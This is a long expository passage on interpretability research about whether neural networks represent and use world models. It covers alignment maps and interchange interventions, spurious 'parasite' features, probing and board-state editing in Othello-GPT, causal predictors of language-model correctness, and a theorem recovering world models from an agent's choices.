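They measured success by *interchange-intervention accuracy*. In one of their tasks, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and it names the other one. To test this, an experimenter runs the model on this sentence and on another in which the first person is the giver, and translates both sets of activations. The experimenter then copies the coordinates for the variable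 from the second sentence into the first, translates back and lets the model finish. Under the algorithm, the answer should now be "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. With a complex, non-linear alignment map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, with parameters that were still random. These models cannot solve the task, so they do not meet the theorem's last assumption. A network can therefore get a perfect score on this measure without having learned anything.

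A smaller experiment used the task with two pairs. In a trained three-layer network, linear alignment maps found the two comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network makes them. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained network. However, for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small to find this algorithm, so a map can be hard to learn even when the theorem shows that it exists.

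### Restricting researchers to linear maps

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, which compute weighted sums of activations. This rules out the theorem's elaborate constructions. The way networks compute also supports this restriction. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so later units can easily read a feature that is encoded linearly.

The results on the largest Pythia model seem to support the restriction. The model began to learn the two-name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify this preference. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task,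 which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task.

Networks can encode variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols, storing each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. The networks separate symbol from position, which no fixed weighted sum can do. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss a variable that the networks use.

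Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". An English speaker would continue both with "is". Suppose a model chooses the next verb using a value *n*, which is negative for "is" and positive for "are". The model also has a value *g*, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but no later part of the model uses *g*. After both phrases, *n* is −1.

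An alignment map can use *g* and *n* − *g* as coordinates for the same states. For the man, *n* − *g* is 0. If an experimenter copies *g* = +1 from the woman's sentence and leaves *n* − *g* at 0, translating back through the map changes *n* to +1, and the model continues with "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. That is true of neither English nor the model, and the result appears only because the map linked two unrelated values.

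The same thing happened in real models. *Parasite Features* reports linear maps that produced this false link between gender and verbs in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. A more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a linear map found a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 that seemed to do this. Copying in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changed the model's answer from 91 to 81.

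But when the researchers removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model still answered 98.8% of such problems correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions had about as little effect. This is strong evidence that the model never used the variable, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Rotations, a more limited kind of linear map, did not find the carrying variable. But they are not safe in general, since *Parasite Features* also proves that rotations can create false links under stricter assumptions. Linearity is therefore a useful first restriction, but a linear map is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding what a network uses.

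### Controls and new inputs

Researchers can also keep powerful maps and try to measure how much of a probe's success is due to the map. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for this, in which a researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well as it did with a real property, such as whether the word is a noun, its success with the real property shows mainly that it can memorise.

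*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) suggests a related control, based on Hewitt and Liang's work, which replaces the early layers of the network with a random function. If an equally simple probe can find the same feature in the random function's output, finding it in the network is not evidence that the layers learned it. The untrained Pythia models amount to such a control, and complex alignment maps clearly fail it.

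Researchers are right to use controls, since they shouldn't credit a network with what the map has done. But if a map scores 95% on a trained network and 60% on a random one, they still have to decide whether the difference is large enough, because the control doesn't set a threshold. A comparison with a random network may also fail to reveal the false link between gender and verbs. That link depends on directions that a trained network has and a random one may lack, so the map could score much higher on the trained network and still be wrong about it.

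A stronger requirement is that the mapping predict what the system does with new inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair separately, as the first algorithm does, and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, because only the second pair has to be handled differently. There is no reason to expect this of the second circuit, because it has no separate comparison of the second pair to reuse.

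Some evidence suggests that real mappings can pass such a test. Geiger and colleagues cite work on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. By contrast, a non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names.

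This requirement is the best motivated of the three, because people usually want to know about a network's inner workings to predict what it will do next. It also rules out the coffee, whose mapping doesn't predict where the robot will go on its next trip. But whether a mapping passes depends on how new the inputs are. The non-linear maps that scored 100% on untrained models did so on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar. The linear maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on new examples of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restrictions may differ between tasks and between brains and machines. Someone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify the range of inputs for which the mapping is supposed to hold.

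### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues include restrictions on the mapping in their definition of "world model". Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is the living room. A camera turns it into images *X*, the first part of the network turns the images into activations *Z*, and the rest turns those into motor commands *Y*. The proposed model *M* is a floor plan with the robot's position marked.

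There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. A person can simplify the room directly into a plan, which is a function *φ* from *W* to *M*. The other route goes through the camera (*α*), the first part of the network (*f*₁) and a probe (*g*) that reads the plan from the activations. The activations contain the world model if both routes always lead to the same plan:

*φ* = *g*(*f*₁(*α*)).

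In practice, Li and colleagues expect the two sides to agree only approximately.

If *φ* and *g* could be any functions, the definition would be trivial, since one could pick any *g* and call whatever it produced a model. The researcher must therefore specify in advance a class of simple functions for each. For *g*, these are often linear functions. It is harder to say what makes *φ* simple, because nobody has a mathematical description of something like a living room. Li and colleagues suggest functions that people can describe in understandable terms, which they admit is vague. This criterion also ties the definition to human concepts, which a network's features may not match.

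Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input data. This excludes the table robot's position, because the probe that finds it in the stored history would work just as well on the incoming wheel counts.

The condition excludes more than one might expect. If researchers count how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text, simple weighted sums of these counts already yield a rough model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Other researchers have found linear representations of geography inside language models, but Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the models learned them in this sense.

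Their other example comes from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change over time. A swinging pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and its speed. Suppose a network receives only a series of angles and learns to predict the next one. Two successive angles are enough to estimate roughly how fast the pendulum is moving, so finding both angle and speed inside the network with a probe doesn't necessarily show that the network has discovered a hidden quantity. Takens proved that for a system with *n* dimensions, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to form a faithful copy of the whole system. For the pendulum, five angles in a row are enough, so the copy may already be in the data.

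The second condition is that the world model be *emergent*, which means that no equally simple function can read it from the output. If developers train a network to report whether a review is positive, it is no surprise that an inner layer contains this information, because the task requires it. Li and colleagues add a separate causal condition to address whether the later layers use the world model.

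The "learned" and "emergent" conditions are well suited to finding out whether a network has achieved something surprising, but less suited to deciding whether it has a world model at all. If the map robot received a complete floor plan at the start of each trip and copied it into memory, its map would fail the "learned" condition because the plan was already in the input, even though the search routine would use the map just as before. A robot whose job was to print an accurate plan of every building it explored would fail the "emergent" condition because its output contained the plan.

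## Carrying information and using it: tests on neural networks

Even a simple mapping that works on new inputs can identify a state that the rest of the network does not use. To distinguish such states from those the network uses, Baker and colleagues group their four properties into three levels. At Level 1, a state only has to carry information. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that other parts of the system could use. At Level 3, those parts must actually use it.

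The levels treat errors differently. Suppose someone wearing prism glasses that swap left and right reaches for a cup on the wrong side. At Level 1 there is no error, because the person's visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as before. At Level 2, a state can be wrong relative to a task or to a way of reading it. At Level 3, researchers look for the state that caused the wrong reach, and they may find that the brain misused good information.

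Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. Retraining a network for a new task requires only Level 2, but explaining how the network performs its present task requires Level 3. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker's group informally asked visitors to its poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used in print. Some visitors used a higher level in their thinking than in print, but none did the reverse. This suggests that researchers often suspect that a system uses a state when they can show only that the state is readable.

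### Three criteria and three experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a neural network's activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information for its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding also proposes an experiment to test each criterion. The experiments split the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers turn an input into activations and the later layers turn those activations into an output.

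In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" for the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". The hypothesis is that some layer represents whether a noun is singular or plural.

To test for *information*, researchers train a probe. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information they share is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

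If half the nouns are singular, *H*(*Z*), the uncertainty about a noun's grammatical number, is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So if the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number. If the loss were 0.9 bits, we could conclude only that they carry at least 0.1 bits, though a better probe might find more.

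To test whether a network uses a piece of information, such as a noun's number (singular or plural), researchers erase it and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers read number, so Harding requires that the edit make number harder to recover for every successful probe that could plausibly read the activations as those layers do. The edit must also leave other information alone. If it damaged information about tense as well, worse performance would not show that the network uses number. Researchers can check for such damage by training probes for other properties and comparing their predictions before and after the edit.

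Researchers test for *misrepresentation* by changing a state so that later layers read a different value of a property from it, such as a word's part of speech. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that it may have done so because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

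Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories of content, not as a definition. They are relative to a task and do not determine whether a model's states are about the world or only about text.

### Whether error and task belong in the criteria

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use this information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Harding's criteria, these conditions do not mention a particular task or require that the state could misrepresent.

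Yetman objects to task-relativity on the grounds that a representation should explain more than one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any other two points in the city. That is a good reason to want general representations, but an experiment on one task can support a claim only about that task. Harding's relative claims are closer to the evidence, while Yetman's make predictions that further experiments can test.

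Yetman drops the misrepresentation requirement because accuracy alone does not explain success. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. Someone who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. These cases show that false representations don't always lead to failure, nor accurate ones to success. But Harding requires only that a state could be false, and the highway map meets that requirement because most of it is false.

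*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for beliefs because the paper already requires beliefs to be accurate, which makes sense only for states that could also be inaccurate. It also requires beliefs to be coherent and the system to represent truth uniformly across subjects. A representation of whether a noun is singular or plural does not have to meet either of these two requirements.

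Yetman counts feature detectors as standard examples of representations, so the four conditions do not support Ramsey's strict view. Without the possibility of error, the four conditions are also close to Baker and colleagues' Level 3.

### A network that learned Othello

Researchers have run most of these tests on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The main experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and the network is tiny compared with current language models. It remains a standard example because its "world" is a board whose state anyone can calculate exactly.

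In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of the game lists only the squares where the players moved, so a reader has to work out which discs have changed colour and how often.

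Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no rules, colours or picture of a board. In games it had not seen, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

The network could in theory have memorised games, like the table robot with its list of histories. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games. Yetman takes this as strong evidence against a look-up table. The result rules out a table of whole games, but not a large set of smaller rules that also work after a different opening.

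Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They also examined a network trained on about 112,000 championship games and, as a control, an untrained network.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
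| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The probes do better than guessing even on the untrained network, because random activations preserve some information about the moves. But the non-linear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on that network, so the probe's complexity does not explain its success on the trained networks. The trained network from which the probes recovered the board less accurately also made more illegal predictions, 5.17%.

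These results seemed to show that the network encodes the board in a non-linear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", whereas linear probes reached at most 75% accuracy with "black", "white" and "empty".

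The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two values, *am* + *bt*. This sum is *a* + *b* or −(*a* + *b*) for black discs, and *a* − *b* or −(*a* − *b*) for white discs. Both pairs are centred on zero, so no threshold can separate black from white.

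A researcher who had looked only for piece colours, using only linear probes, would have concluded that the network barely tracked the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear code for the board relative to the player, even in a network with a single layer.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered its activations until their probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They left the record of moves unchanged. If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move therefore counts as two errors, because it takes the place of a legal one.

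In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position after the edit. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially hard to explain with a table that pairs game records with moves, because no game record leads to those positions.

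Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added a fixed vector to the activations, in the direction that their probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". The edited model averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they emptied a square.

The effects are also specific. Suppose four neighbouring squares in a line contain "mine", "yours", "yours" and "empty", so the current player can legally move on the empty square. If the first disc changes to "yours", this line no longer makes the move legal, while a change in a distant corner makes no difference. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured how much less probable the network's preferred move became. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had large effects, and other squares almost always had smaller ones. One would expect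 this pattern if the network uses a map of the board.

A single edit did not always last. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed a disc's colour in the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the edit in later layers to control the output. The later layers still had access to activations from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed.

### Shortcuts and local rules

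If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board would appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the board often does not appear earlier, and that this becomes more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty, and a growing share of those are legal moves. The network may therefore use a shortcut, such as checking whether one player's discs surround an empty square.

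Yet edits to the board state still worked in 1,000 endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues infer that the network has several circuits and still uses the board state in endgames. A more cautious reading is that the board state can control predictions in endgames, whether or not it normally does. The edit puts a strong signal into a pathway, and later layers may respond to it even if they would otherwise rely on the shortcut.

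The network also seems to work out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small area of it. Its estimate of who owns a disc often moves back and forth from layer to layer, as if different rules were adding evidence for and against. It could not replay a game one move per layer, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Still, nobody has ruled out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

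These rules describe how the network computes the board state, not whether later layers use it. The map robot's grid would still be a map if hundreds of crude rules had filled in its squares. But the network's reliance on such rules weakens the claim that it has a world model in the stronger sense, which includes how the world changes. A person who knows the rule for turning discs can apply it to any position, whereas a set of local rules may fail in positions that rarely occurred in training.

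### Later work on Othello and language models

More recent studies mostly add evidence that other networks carry such information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. Different models learned very similar features, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of one network. But similar features need not have the same use, so this is evidence for Level 2 in Baker and colleagues' terms.

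*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that early layers of an Othello network detect patterns on the board, while deeper layers track how moves change it. The paper also finds features for strategic properties, such as the stability of a disc.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the *formation* of a linear representation from its *use*. A representation has formed if a linear probe can read the feature from the activations, and the network uses it if later computation depends on it. Both can vary with the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A positive result for the squares of an Othello board is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot represents, say, the layout of a city.

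Researchers have also edited the states of much larger models. Yetman describes work by Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and said it was the bridge. When they fixed a feature for brain science at a high value, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

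### How the main positions read the results

The Othello experiments clearly satisfy Harding's information criterion. The edits are strong evidence that the network uses this information, but they differ from the erasing test. Editing the internal state to mark a square as empty gives the later layers a definite but false value for that square. Erasing would leave them with no information about the square, and the network should then do worse on the moves that depend on it.

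The edits also show that the network can misrepresent the board, because researchers can make it predict moves that are legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Mistakes the network makes without any editing would be more informative. Researchers could collect games in which it predicts an illegal move, check whether an error in its internal board explains the prediction, and see whether correcting that error also corrects the move.

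*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the edits as confirming that the board state has a causal role. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out legal moves and then finding that they have arranged two kinds of seeds in the pattern of the game. It concludes that the network has an internal model of an external state. Finding the seeds would not show that the caller looks at them before calling a move, so the comparison supports this conclusion only together with the editing experiments.

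Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to argue that language models meet two of their five conditions for representation, carrying information and having causal power. They consider the worry that a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and calculate a board that the network never calculates. The edits to the activations answer this worry, because if the board existed only in the probe, editing the activations to change it would give no control over the network's moves.

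They rely on work about colours and directions for another condition, that the structure of the representations match the world. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names and asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the names, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the score was 36%. When they assigned names at random, it fell to 13%.

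The model could not have memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have used relations among the colours. This result meets Artiga's demand for evidence that a system uses relations and not only individual matches, although the experiment does not locate the states involved. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

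Ramsey and other defenders of the strict view can accept part of the Othello evidence. The state of one square has no fixed effect on the output, since a "yours" disc helps to make a move legal only if the right discs lie on either side. The later layers must therefore combine the states of several squares, much as the map robot adds up distances. This provides some of the evidence that Krakauer and Ramsey want about how later computations use a state, though the edits show the result of the combination more clearly than the steps that produce it.

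The board state is less clearly decouplable. It normally follows the record of moves, and departs from it only when an experimenter intervenes. A chess network provides better evidence of decoupling. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero has internal states that represent the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends crucially on these states. The future moves have not happened yet, so the states can't simply be responses to them.

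Defenders of functional theories rely mainly on the fact that training preserved the network's internal board state because it helped predict legal moves. On their view, the function of that state is to track the squares, or at least the game as the record describes it. The shortcuts complicate this account, because training may have favoured the board state for predicting moves in the first half of the game and something else for the second half.

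Dennett and Egan could both accept all of these measurements, though Dennett would not need the probes. An observer who ascribes knowledge of the board to the network can predict that it will make legal moves, and after an edit the observer predicts better by ascribing a false belief about one square. This strategy works equally well whether the network uses a board or a shortcut, provided the moves are the same. Egan could describe the whole mechanism as operations on vectors and treat "this disc is mine" as a gloss that connects those operations with the ability to play.

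### Limits of probes and edits

A probe may find something that merely accompanies the feature of interest. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes on a LLaMA model to distinguish true statements from false ones. Accuracy was between 72% and 97% on the six original sets of statements but fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in sentences that contain "not".

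Yetman replies that such a probe still shows the activations carry some information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct by the information criterion. But anyone who used the probe to detect when a model contradicts its own beliefs would get wrong answers as soon as the sentences changed.

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not use on ordinary inputs, as in the case of the false link between gender and verbs. The edits to Claude 3 Sonnet have a related problem. One set a feature to ten times its original value, far outside its normal range, and the model called itself a bridge, which goes beyond behaving as if the topic were bridges. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but smaller edits and erasures would reveal more about what it normally does.

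It is also ambiguous when erasing a state has no effect. The network may normally use that state, but networks often contain several mechanisms that can do the same job, so another may take over. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house. Researchers can check for such backups by running the network again on the same input and removing a different state, or both states at once.

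Finally, a state's effect on behaviour does not determine what the state represents, or whether it represents anything. Baker and colleagues compare two ways of disturbing a frog's hunting. A stroke would change the frog's behaviour without making it act as if anything in particular were there. Stimulating the right cells might make it snap at a worm that isn't there. Both show that the cells matter for hunting, but only the second produces behaviour that fits a specific content, such as a worm being present.

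An effect that fits the content may still not satisfy Ramsey, because triggering the sensor robot's tape detector by hand also produces such an effect.

### Predicting when a model will be right

If a network succeeds by using a certain state, checking that state should let an observer predict whether the network will succeed on an unfamiliar input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model that is small by 2026 standards but, unlike Othello-GPT, was trained on ordinary text.

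Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with a variable that researchers have already located in the model with a linear alignment map. In the task about Juana, Kristi and the mango, for example, one such variable records whether the person who receives the object was introduced first or second. To judge the model's answer to a new sentence, Huang and colleagues copy the variable's value from that sentence into several sentences that the model completes correctly.

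If the model answers the new sentence with the first person introduced, the copied value should make it name the first person in the other sentences too. If this happens only some of the time, the model probably did not compute the variable properly, and its answer to the new sentence is more likely to be wrong. The method works without anyone knowing the right answer.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods. One measures confidence by the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt, regardless of their causal role. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. If a method had several versions, the table gives the best score.

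| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer input | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

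Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings tested. Part of its advantage comes from the method and part from knowing which part of the activations to read. In the task with names in a new language, a simple probe for correctness scored 0.81 when it read the causal variable, but only 0.54 when it read other information in the activations. Both cases used the same kind of probe, so the difference came from the causal role of the state.

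The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about how the model works. On familiar multiple-choice questions, counterfactual simulation did no better than confidence. These questions cover subjects from international law to abstract algebra and have little in common besides their format, so the proposed algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose that when two candidates for the same variable have similar causal effects, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

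This is good evidence that distinguishing information a network uses from information that can merely be read from it is useful. It does not by itself answer Ramsey, since a gunsmith can also predict misfires by inspecting the firing pin. But unlike the state of a firing pin, the value of the variable in the task with names does not determine a particular output. "The first person" leads to "Juana" in one sentence and to another name in the next, so later layers have to combine it with the names in the sentence.

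## What behaviour alone can show

The tests on Othello-GPT required access to its activations. Outsiders rarely have such access to a company's model, so it matters whether they can establish from a system's behaviour alone that it has a world model. The strongest argument that they can comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves.

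### Bets on a sticking door

Suppose a fire door in the map robot's building sticks, so it opens on only 70% of the robot's pushes. An observer who can see neither the door nor the robot's memory can find this percentage by giving the robot goals and watching its first move.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change. A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of all these probabilities. It therefore covers how the world changes, which the board state inside Othello-GPT does not.

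A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The agent has a *failure rate* of *δ* for goals up to depth *n* if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can beep and then get through the door on at most *k* of its next ten pushes, or it can flash its lamp and then get through on more than *k*. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose which outcome to bet on, and its first action reveals that choice.

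| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

With ten pushes, a perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping when the observer raises *k* to 7. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by 10 to get 0.65, close to the true 0.7. With a hundred pushes, the robot would switch at *k* = 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. Testing with ten pushes requires a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each push.

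A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For the door and a failure rate of 0.5, this allows an error of about 0.20 with ten pushes and 0.06 with a hundred. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it keeps to that failure rate on long enough goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, even a perfect robot's answers about ten pushes would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.03, three times the probability itself.

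None of this works for an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. If the observer asks the robot to be through the door after its next move, it would push even if the door opened only 10% of the time. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no limits on the probabilities, because they are always compatible with a world in which every action has the same effect.

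They also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. When they increased the agents' experience from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error for goals of up to 50 attempts fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents were designed to estimate the probabilities and plan with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from agents built to learn one. It doesn't show how well the procedure works on agents built differently.

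*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random. For the partly random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that chose between the bets on the door by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot while knowing nothing about how often the door opens.

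### From recoverable to contained to used

The theorem establishes that a model is *recoverable*. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that agents *contain* world models, and the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, suggests that agents depend on these models. Other researchers have repeated the stronger wording. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language models that simulate environments for agents, cites the result as proof that any sufficiently general agent "must have learned a world model".

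Suppose the table robot's builders extend its table so that each row gives the right move for one history and goal. The observer asks the same questions about the door, sees the same switch at 7 and gets the same estimate of 0.65. But the builders did all the calculations, so the robot has learned nothing, and no part of it stands for how often the door opens.

The table does contain the probability in the sense that anyone with the whole table could calculate it, and this is how Richens and colleagues use "contain". They argue that a network's activations must encode the model because the activations determine the network's choices. But the observer needs the robot's answers to many questions, and the robot only has to pick a bet to answer each one. The information may therefore be spread across everything that shapes the robot's choices, without being present in any single state the robot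 goes through.

Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Showing this requires an intervention. Suppose the map robot stores the number 0.7 for the door, and an engineer changes it to 0.2. With ten pushes, the robot will switch bets at 2 instead of 7, and with a hundred pushes, at 20 instead of 70. It may also start delivering post by the other corridor. To get the same effects in the table robot, the engineer would have to rewrite a separate row for every choice that changes.

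Richens and colleagues warn that relying on interventions risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly after an edit already assumes that it has a causal model. The reasoning would be circular if experimenters assumed that the agent would adapt sensibly, but they make the edit to find out whether it does, and the table robot would fail the test.

For someone who accepts Dennett's view, recovering the probability is enough, because the choices that reveal it also make it useful to ascribe a belief about the door. But the theorem recovers the real environment, whereas an interpreter wants to know how the agent takes the environment to be. The same procedure can show this if the observer assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model. Under that assumption, a robot that switched at 2 would believe that the door opens about 20% of the time. But as Richens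 and colleagues point out, this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

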